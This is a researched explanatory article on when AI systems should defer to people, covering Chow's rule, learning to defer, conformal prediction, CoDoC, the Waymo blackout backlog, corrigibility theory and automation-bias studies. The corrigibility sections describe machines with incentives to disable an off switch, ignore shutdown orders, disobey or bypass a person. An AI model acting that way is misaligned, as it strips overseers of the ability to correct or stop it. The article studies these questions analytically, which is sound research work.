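Passing a doubtful case to a person may prevent an error, but the review takes time and the person may also get it wrong. A system should therefore pass a case to a person only when the expected harm from a machine error outweighs the expected harm from a human error plus the time the review takes.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow of IBM devised his 1970 rule for abstention for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. His paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, gives a cost to errors, to correct answers and to rejections, in which the machine leaves a pattern for someone to inspect. The machine should reject a pattern when its highest probability for any label is below 1 − *t*, where:

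*t* = (cost of rejection − cost of correct answer) ÷ (cost of error − cost of correct answer)

Chow used one fixed cost for a rejection. If the case goes to a person who can also be wrong, this cost has to include the person's expected errors. When a correct answer costs nothing, the rule becomes:

threshold = 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost) − person's error rate

Suppose an error costs 100 dollars, a review costs 10 dollars and the person errs 5% of the time. Passing a case to the person then costs 10 + 5 = 15 dollars on average. If the system answers with confidence *p*, the expected cost is 100 × (1 − *p*) dollars, which is more than 15 when *p* is below 85%, so a case with 80% confidence should go to the person. But people may also make more mistakes on cases where the system has low confidence. If the person errs on 20% of them, passing one on costs 30 dollars and the threshold falls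 to 70%, so the system should decide the same case itself.

Sometimes no case is worth deferring. With only two possible answers, the model's top answer always has a probability of at least 50%. In this example, if the person erred on 40% of the doubtful cases, the threshold would drop to 50% and no case would fall below it.

Chow also showed that each further deferral prevents fewer errors. When the machine's confidence is about 50%, it is wrong about half the time, so deferring 100 such cases removes about 50 machine errors. Deferring 100 cases with a confidence of about 85% removes only about 15, and the person spends time on the other 85, which the machine would have got right.

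The rule needs accurate probabilities only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. An error matters when it moves a case across the threshold. For example, a model might state 80% confidence on 400 cases but get only 60% of them right. With a threshold of 70%, it would answer them all at an average cost of 40 each, when deferring them would have cost 30 each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

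### Learning who is more likely to be right

Human error rates vary between cases, and a single average rate leaves that out. Suppose a model is 75% confident in its reading of each of two scans, and radiologists misread 5% of scans like the first and 40% of scans like the second. With the same costs as before, answering has an expected cost of 25 for either scan. Deferring has an expected cost of 15 for the first and 50 for the second, so only the first should go to a radiologist.

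Learning to defer is a group of methods that estimate such differences from past cases. Their training data must include people's decisions as well as the right answers. For a model that the developer cannot change, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the best rule, which is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set amount.

Developers can also train the model and the deferral rule together. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give the loss for each case as:

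- if the model decides: loss = model's error
- if the person decides: loss = *α* × person's error + *δ*

An error counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. The number *δ* is the cost of asking the person, and *α* sets how heavily the person's errors count. This loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between values, so developers train with a smoother substitute. An early version by Madras and colleagues is:

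loss = (1 − *s*) × model's cross-entropy + *s* × person's cross-entropy

Here *s* is close to 1 for cases that the rule tends to defer. If *s* is 0.9 for one kind of scan, the model's mistakes on those scans count only a tenth as much in training. The model can then improve on the cases it decides itself, even if it gets worse at those that radiologists read well. However, this division of work suits the people whose decisions were in the training data and may not suit their replacements.

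*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) contrasts this joint training with a two-stage method, in which the developer leaves a finished model unchanged and trains only the deferral rule. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually needs the two-stage method because it cannot retrain the model.

Staff may have time for only some of the cases that would benefit from review. Pugnana and colleagues prove that the system should then pass reviewers the cases where human input is expected to reduce the loss most. If reviewers can handle 100 of 1,000 cases, they should get the 100 with the largest expected reduction, or fewer if review is expected to help in fewer than 100.

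Even the best deferral rule can waste information, because either the machine or the person makes the whole decision. Pugnana and colleagues constructed a task in which two yes-or-no facts determine which of four answers is correct. The machine has one fact, such as one taken from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor learns the other by talking to the patient. Each can narrow the four answers to two, so each is right half the time, and no deferral rule can raise accuracy above 50%. If the doctor gives the machine the missing fact, accuracy rises to 100%.

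Doctors assessing bleeding in the gut may consider whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a standard risk score with nine variables leaves out. Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose learning to ask, in which the system requests information from a person and a second model combines it with the original data. In their experiments, learning to ask did better than learning to defer when experts supplied more than a prediction.

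### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that has a guaranteed chance of including the right one, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A system can decide a case itself when the set contains one answer, and pass it to a person when the set contains several.

Suppose a hospital wants a 90% guarantee and has 19 scans with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. For each scan, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. It ranks these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18 as the cut-off. If that score is 0.70, the set for a new scan includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

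| New scan | Bleed | Tumour | Normal | Set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 5% | 3% | Bleed | Decide |
| B | 55% | 35% | 10% | Bleed, tumour | Defer |

If the new scan comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18. This is true even for a poor model, although its sets will be larger. The 90% is an average over possible groups of 19 scans, so the cut-off from one small group may do noticeably better or worse.

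The method assumes that the scans are exchangeable, which means that any order of the 20 was equally likely. A new scanner or a change in the mix of patients can break this assumption, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

Statisticians call this a coverage guarantee, where coverage means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of cases that the system answers. The guarantee does not limit the error rate among the cases the system decides itself, so the hospital has to measure that rate separately. Out of 1,000 scans, about 100 sets may miss the correct diagnosis. Suppose the system passes 500 scans to a person because their sets contain several diagnoses, and all of those sets include the correct one. The misses then all fall among the 500 scans that the system decides alone, and its error rate on those is about 20%.

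### CoDoC and past medical scans

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google and DeepMind use the two-stage method to build CoDoC, a system that decides whether to accept a diagnostic model's prediction or defer to clinicians. CoDoC learns from past cases, using the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed result, such as from a biopsy. It estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, and defers to the clinicians in the score ranges where they do better.

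A simpler method would try many cut-offs and keep the ones that worked best on past cases. When those cases include few cancers, many cut-offs work equally well, and some of them fail on new patients. CoDoC avoids this by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a US dataset when it had little data to learn from.

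The main test used UK mammograms from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Two readers had examined each mammogram, with a third opinion in some cases. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were cleared.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
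| Two readers, no AI | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

CoDoC found about as many cancers as the two readers with a third of the work. By these figures, false alarms fell by about a fifth, though the researchers report a 25% reduction. Although CoDoC had no data on age, it deferred a larger share of the scans from women over 70, a group in which the AI was much worse than the human reader at clearing healthy women. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC did not outperform the reader in that group.

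In a US dataset with a different AI model, CoDoC matched the single reader's sensitivity, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, and cut human readings by 53%. The test included 7,074 examinations but only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity estimate is much less certain than the specificity estimate.

Deferral did not always help. In Dhaka, Bangladesh, radiologists and five commercial AI systems had read chest X-rays from 23,954 people to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. CoDoC improved the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points and kept sensitivity about the same, but it needed a radiologist's reading for one in every three or four people. It did not clearly improve the other two systems, which were already much better than the radiologists.

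Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether any other rule could have improved those two systems. They let CoDoC learn from the test data and defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this advantage, the results barely improved. A hospital with enough past cases could run the same check before paying for a deferral system.

All these results come from past records, in which clinicians made their decisions without CoDoC choosing their cases. They might read scans differently if a machine sent them only the doubtful ones. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting hypothetical, and Dvijotham and colleagues said that prospective studies would have to confirm the benefit. Mammography trials have since taken up that question.

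### When reviewers are busy

Chow's rule treats the cost of a review as fixed, but a case sent to a busy reviewer has to wait. Suppose each case already in the queue adds 3 to the cost of deferring another. In the example where the person errs 5% of the time, the threshold falls from 85% when the queue is empty to 70% with five cases waiting and 55% with ten.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) also counts the delay that deferring a case causes for later cases. It shows that the best threshold falls as the queue grows. This threshold must be set outside the model, like the one Zhang and colleagues tested, because developers cannot retrain a model every time the queue changes.

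A system that learns while in use gets feedback on its answers only when it defers, because nobody checks the cases it handles alone. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of question, it stops deferring those questions and receives no further evidence of its mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a low estimate of accuracy that is still consistent with the evidence so far. The system defers more at first, then less as reviewers confirm its answers.

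Simulations tested the method with small language models, using the agreement among 20 answers to each question as the measure of confidence. On medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When all 20 answers agreed, one model was right 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. A system that treated agreement as the probability of being right incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of the new method. When reviewers could fall behind, methods that took account of the queue generally did far better than those that ignored it.

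The simulations assumed that reviewers were always right and that each question arrived independently of the others. The second assumption fails when one event makes many cases doubtful at once.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. A backlog formed, and delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

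Waymo did not say in its account how many cars got stuck. Wang (2026) reported in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to a hearing summary from the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that emergency workers waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once.

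Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). San Francisco's emergency agencies cited three events in a filing to the regulator in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but said their records were incomplete. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause of the stalls appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the cars.

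A made-up example shows how such a backlog forms. A fleet of cars crosses 1,000 junctions an hour and asks for help at 2% of them, an average of 20 requests an hour. Two workers can each answer 20 requests an hour. They are enough if the requests are independent, because the hourly total will almost never reach 40. Then a power cut puts all the cars in the same unfamiliar situation, and they ask for help at 30% of junctions. In one hour, 300 requests arrive and the workers answer 40, leaving 260, so the last car in the queue would wait six and a half hours.

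Average workload would give little warning of this. The fleet normally makes about 14,400 requests in a 30-day month, and the extra 280 would raise the total by only 2%. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how a system can learn who should handle each task while keeping workloads within long-run limits, but staff can stay within a monthly limit and still be overwhelmed for an hour.

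Each car's request may also be reasonable by itself. If a reply will take a few seconds, a car that is 80% sure it can proceed should ask for help when the threshold is 85%. But the calculation is wrong when hundreds of cars make it at once, because each one ignores the delay it causes for the others.

Lowering the threshold as the queue grows would reduce the backlog, but cars would cross junctions with less certainty in the conditions they know least well. In the model that Saketos and colleagues use, the system must give its own answer when the queue is full. A car can instead stop somewhere safe without waiting for a reply. This helps only if it can leave the junction first, since a car that stops in the middle blocks everyone else.

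Operators can also answer a question once for all the cars it affects. Waymo said it would give its whole fleet information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This could replace hundreds of separate confirmations, but if the information were wrong, many cars could make the same mistake at once. An operator could also stop accepting new trips when the queue reaches a set length, deal first with cars that are blocking emergency vehicles, and reserve staff for the emergency hotline.

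Extra staff would also help, but the made-up fleet would need 15 workers instead of two to handle 300 requests an hour, and most would have little to do on a normal day. The 2017 Robohub essay noted that supervision becomes more expensive as the number of decisions grows, because people check them one at a time, whereas an improvement to an algorithm applies to every decision. Waymo designed its confirmation procedure during its early deployment and acknowledged that the procedure now had to suit a larger fleet.

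Operators can look for such problems before an emergency. An expert quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) said the power cut was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Koopman recommended that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A drill would test the limits of Waymo's staff only if many cars sent requests for help at once, because one car at a dark junction would not create a queue.

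## Would a machine unsure of its goals accept correction?

The deferral rules in the last section deal with doubt about facts, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. They assume that the developer has decided what counts as an error and how serious each error is. But a system can have correct facts and still pursue the wrong goal. A travel assistant may have a hotel's exact price but no information about whether the customer would rather have comfort or save money.

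A wrong goal can be harder to correct than a wrong fact, because a machine usually cannot achieve its goal after someone shuts it down. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot could therefore gain by disabling its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Researchers call a system corrigible if it doesn't resist correction. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes a 2015 definition under which such a system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, and tends to repair or report broken safety measures.

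Russell's group at Berkeley proposed encouraging a machine to accept correction by making it unsure of its goal. The group models the situation as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the principles behind this approach. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

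### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. A machine is considering an action that has value *U* to a person. The machine does not know *U*, which may be negative, but it can estimate how likely each value is. It has three options:

- act without asking, for a payoff of *U*
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0
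- propose the action and let the person decide, for a payoff of *U* if the person allows it and 0 if the person switches the machine off

Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring to a person who always judges rightly yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The machine therefore does best by leaving its off switch working, even though no rule requires it to.

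The incentive to defer is the difference between deferring and the better of the other two options:

incentive = expected value of deferring − max(expected value of *U*, 0)

According to the theorem, this incentive is never negative if the person allows every action with a *U* of at least 0 and stops all the rest. If the machine also assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*, the incentive is greater than zero. In the example, it is 6 − 2 = 4.

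The machine has an incentive to defer because the person's decision carries information about *U*. If a coin toss controlled the switch, deferring would yield only 1, and the machine would do better by acting.

The result depends on other assumptions. The person and the machine must want the same outcome, and the person's decision must be the machine's only further source of information about *U*. The game must also last only one round, and asking must not reduce the payoff. Freedman and Gleave (2022) question the last two assumptions in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. Over many rounds, the machine would have a reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would also end its chances to learn and act later. If asking the person reduced the payoff by 4 in the example, the machine would have no reason to defer even to a perfect judge.

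### When people make mistakes

If the person misjudges a share *e* of both good and bad actions, deferring yields 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 30% this is 3, which is still better than acting. At 40% it is 2, the same as acting. Since the possible gain and loss are equal here, the machine should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is, much as in Chow's rule when review is free.

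Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. For more capable people, they assume that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Under their formula, someone who errs 30% of the time when 10 points are at stake errs only about 1% of the time when 50 are. This would make deferring safest when the stakes are highest, but people can also misjudge an important decision because it is difficult. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of human error.

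When a machine is already confident, even rare errors in understanding a human's answers can remove its reason to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The assistant believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. If the assistant misheard 2% of her answers, asking would be worth only 39.7. Neth adds that a machine designed to give special weight to the worst case may avoid asking, because the answer could mislead it.

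In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a machine that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders. They proved that acting on the best inference does at least as well on average as obeying every order, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. The machine can gain this advantage only by disobeying. In simulations, it obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

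The proof assumes that the machine's model includes everything the person cares about. A cleaning robot whose model leaves out noise, for example, may treat a parent's order to stop vacuuming beside a sleeping baby as a mistake. When Milli and colleagues removed relevant features from the model, the machine disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the machine more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

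The researchers therefore recommend models with too many features over models with too few. They also tested a machine that obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether its model could account for them. If the model could not, the machine went on obeying. They concluded that machines should eventually decide when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

### When the machine starts out wrong

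In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that a programming error can remove a machine's incentive to defer. In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of machines, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. A faulty machine is still unsure which outcome will occur, but it values both more than the safe action or shutdown. No instruction can change its choice, so it ignores an order to shut down.

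The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no action is worth more than 2, the average result is negative whatever the person does. Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey the shutdown order. The person can now order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Hard-coding fails if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the off switch works. Carey considers rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown, but a large reward makes a sound machine shut down as well. If the reward only matches what the machine would otherwise expect to receive, even the smallest benefit from avoiding the switch will lead the machine to avoid it. He argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified part of the system, because people need an off switch most when the rest of the system has failed.

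A machine can also be impossible to correct even if its program has no errors. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks. After two blocks, the shape the person wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape can take it at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person chooses blocks as if working alone, so a block at the side doubles the odds it gives to the person's shape. If it initially gave that shape a probability of 30%, the block raises this only to 46%, and the robot completes the wrong shape. A block on top would not help either, because it fits only the wrong shape.

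Lazarski and Fisac solve this for a limited class of games by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves to communicate the goal. The robot can then identify the shape from a single move, whatever it believed at first. They tested the method on the block-building task.

### When the machine has finished learning

Another objection is that the machine's uncertainty protects people only while it lasts. A machine that has learned all it can about human wishes may have no reason left to defer, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference. The table shows what happens in the earlier example, with an action worth +10 or −10, as the machine becomes surer that the action is good.

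| Machine's probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 99%, a perfect judge adds almost nothing, and deferring to the fallible person makes the expected result worse.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, raised this objection against Russell's approach. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. The AI has a reason to study people until it knows the colour, but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

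One reply is that a machine that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correction. If it is 99% sure that an action is good, and that confidence is accurate, acting is right 99 times in 100. But if only 60% of the actions it is 99% sure about are good, acting yields 2 on average, whereas deferring to the fallible person would yield 5. The objection therefore matters most when the machine has confidently learned the wrong thing, as in Carey's example. Critics want corrigibility as a safeguard for this case, but uncertainty about goals cannot provide it once the machine is wrongly certain.

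Keeping the machine permanently unsure would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it more incentive to defer but eventually made it less valuable, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The researchers also acknowledged that a machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

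Other proposals do not rely on the machine being unsure of its goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference above the machine's task. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for an agent with no preference between running for a shorter or longer time, which would remove its reason to resist shutdown.

### When each side knows something different

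The original game assumes that the person knows at least as much as the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files with a program the machine has obtained. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the machine knows whether the program is the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the payoff from running the program in each.

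| Operating system | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine instead runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The machine therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person who wants the same outcome.

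If the person knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always defer without losing value. But giving the person only some of the missing information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the full number, the machine does best by running one of the two types of program without asking. Garber and colleagues also constructed games in which allowing the machine one more possible message changes the best plan from always deferring to almost never deferring.

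In these games the person's average payoff rises even as the machine defers less. This is a safety problem if the payoffs leave out something the person values, as they easily could in practice. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations arise in the real world.

### Has anyone built such a machine?

Researchers have trained assistants that start out unsure of the goal, but no work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether this uncertainty keeps a trained system from interfering with its off switch. The closest large experiment is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The person could see a plan of the house, but the assistant had to infer it from more than 10^400 possibilities.

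An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses lost points, a collapse similar to the one Che and colleagues saw in models that could abstain. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict both the finished house and the person's next move, and planned the assistant's actions by searching over possible moves. The assistant practised with a simulated builder based partly on recordings of five people.

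With the assistant's help, the simulated builder needed 179 actions per house instead of 245. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. But the game had no off switch. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the experiment did not test a machine with badly wrong beliefs about the goal.

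Laidlaw and colleagues left language models to future work. Later in 2025, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* stated that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents, and proposed a method that tracks several guesses about a user's goals during a conversation. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) went further and trained language models to work out a hidden task before committing to an answer. The model earns more reward the higher it ranks the user's real task, and loses some with each turn of conversation.

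Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the theory without training. Their software has a language model list what the user might mean and simulate the user's answers to a possible question. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the burden on the user. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer, the software often answered first and waited for the correction. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly to differences in how easily users could make corrections, and generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

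## Do people catch a machine's mistakes, and does showing its uncertainty help?

Deferral rules and off switches both give a person the final decision, which is useful only if that person's judgement is good enough. Researchers have tested this judgement in medicine, education and general problem-solving, often by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. A doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis that the software proposes, or overlook a tumour because the software did not mark it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that specialists in aviation safety first described the bias. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and checking takes several minutes, relying on it is often reasonable and not simply lazy, but the five errors then get through.

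The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. An operator who rarely runs the process by hand gets out of practice, yet has to take control when something unusual has happened and skill matters most. Staying alert is also hard when the process almost never goes wrong. Improving the automation makes both problems worse, because failures become rarer. If Bainbridge is right, people will miss errors while the machine is running and perform worse when it is switched off.

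### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To compare tests with different scoring, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

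People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. If only task performance mattered, it would usually have been better to use the stronger of the two alone.

Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and a person corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Then:

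accuracy together = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *s*

If a person corrects half of a machine's errors and spoils a tenth of its right answers, accuracy rises from 60% to 60 + 20 − 6 = 74% for a weaker machine, but falls from 90% to 90 + 5 − 9 = 86% for a better one, even though the person is equally good at spotting errors in both cases. Review also lowered accuracy when GPT-4 checked its own mathematics.

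The experiments fit this pattern. The combination beat both people and the AI, by 0.46, where people alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. People alone recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and reached 69% with the AI's advice, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time and reached 90% with advice, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures.

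Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human review works best where the person is better than the machine, which is where organisations have the least reason to use a machine. They may still want a person involved for legal or ethical reasons, which these scores do not measure.

The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI lowered performance when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, as in a diagnosis. In tasks such as writing or making images, the combination did slightly better than the stronger of the two, though chance could explain the gain. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that people and AI each handled the parts they were better at.

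A later analysis covers generative AI, which most of the earlier experiments did not use. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the papers and extract the figures. Across the 420 papers the agents included, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong.

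The later shortfall is larger than the earlier one, but the margins of error overlap. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on supervising AI, notes that the original analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023, which also complicates any claim of a trend. Together, the two analyses give no sign that people have become better at improving on what an AI can do alone.

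### Conversation and one-way advice

Most of these experiments gave people a finished answer to accept or reject. People may do better when they can question the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered questions first alone and then in conversation with a language model.

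People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, scored 39% alone but still raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. People working with GPT-4o changed a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29% of questions, and a right answer to a wrong one on an estimated 8.6%.

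Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. Wherever the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. Those who saw the advice got only 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or themselves.

The comparison suggests that asking questions helps people find errors, but it cannot prove this because the two experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and AI systems. People's skill at working with the AI was also partly separate from their skill at solving problems alone. Those who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more from it but did no better on their own. An organisation that picks reviewers only for their expertise may therefore miss some of the people best suited to the job.

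### What happens when the advice is wrong

The clearest evidence of automation bias comes from experiments with planted errors. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

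| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The size of the effect may be different in a clinic, because the researchers had made up the suggestions, nearly a third of them were wrong, and no patient would be harmed by a mistake.

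A missing warning can mislead people as much as a wrong one. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This is an early result, because the experiment had so few readers and its test set was full of unusual errors.

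Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, they recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Other physicians marked their reasoning without knowing who had received which advice.

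Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on each by about 23 points. The drop was probably larger for physicians who relied on the advice, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

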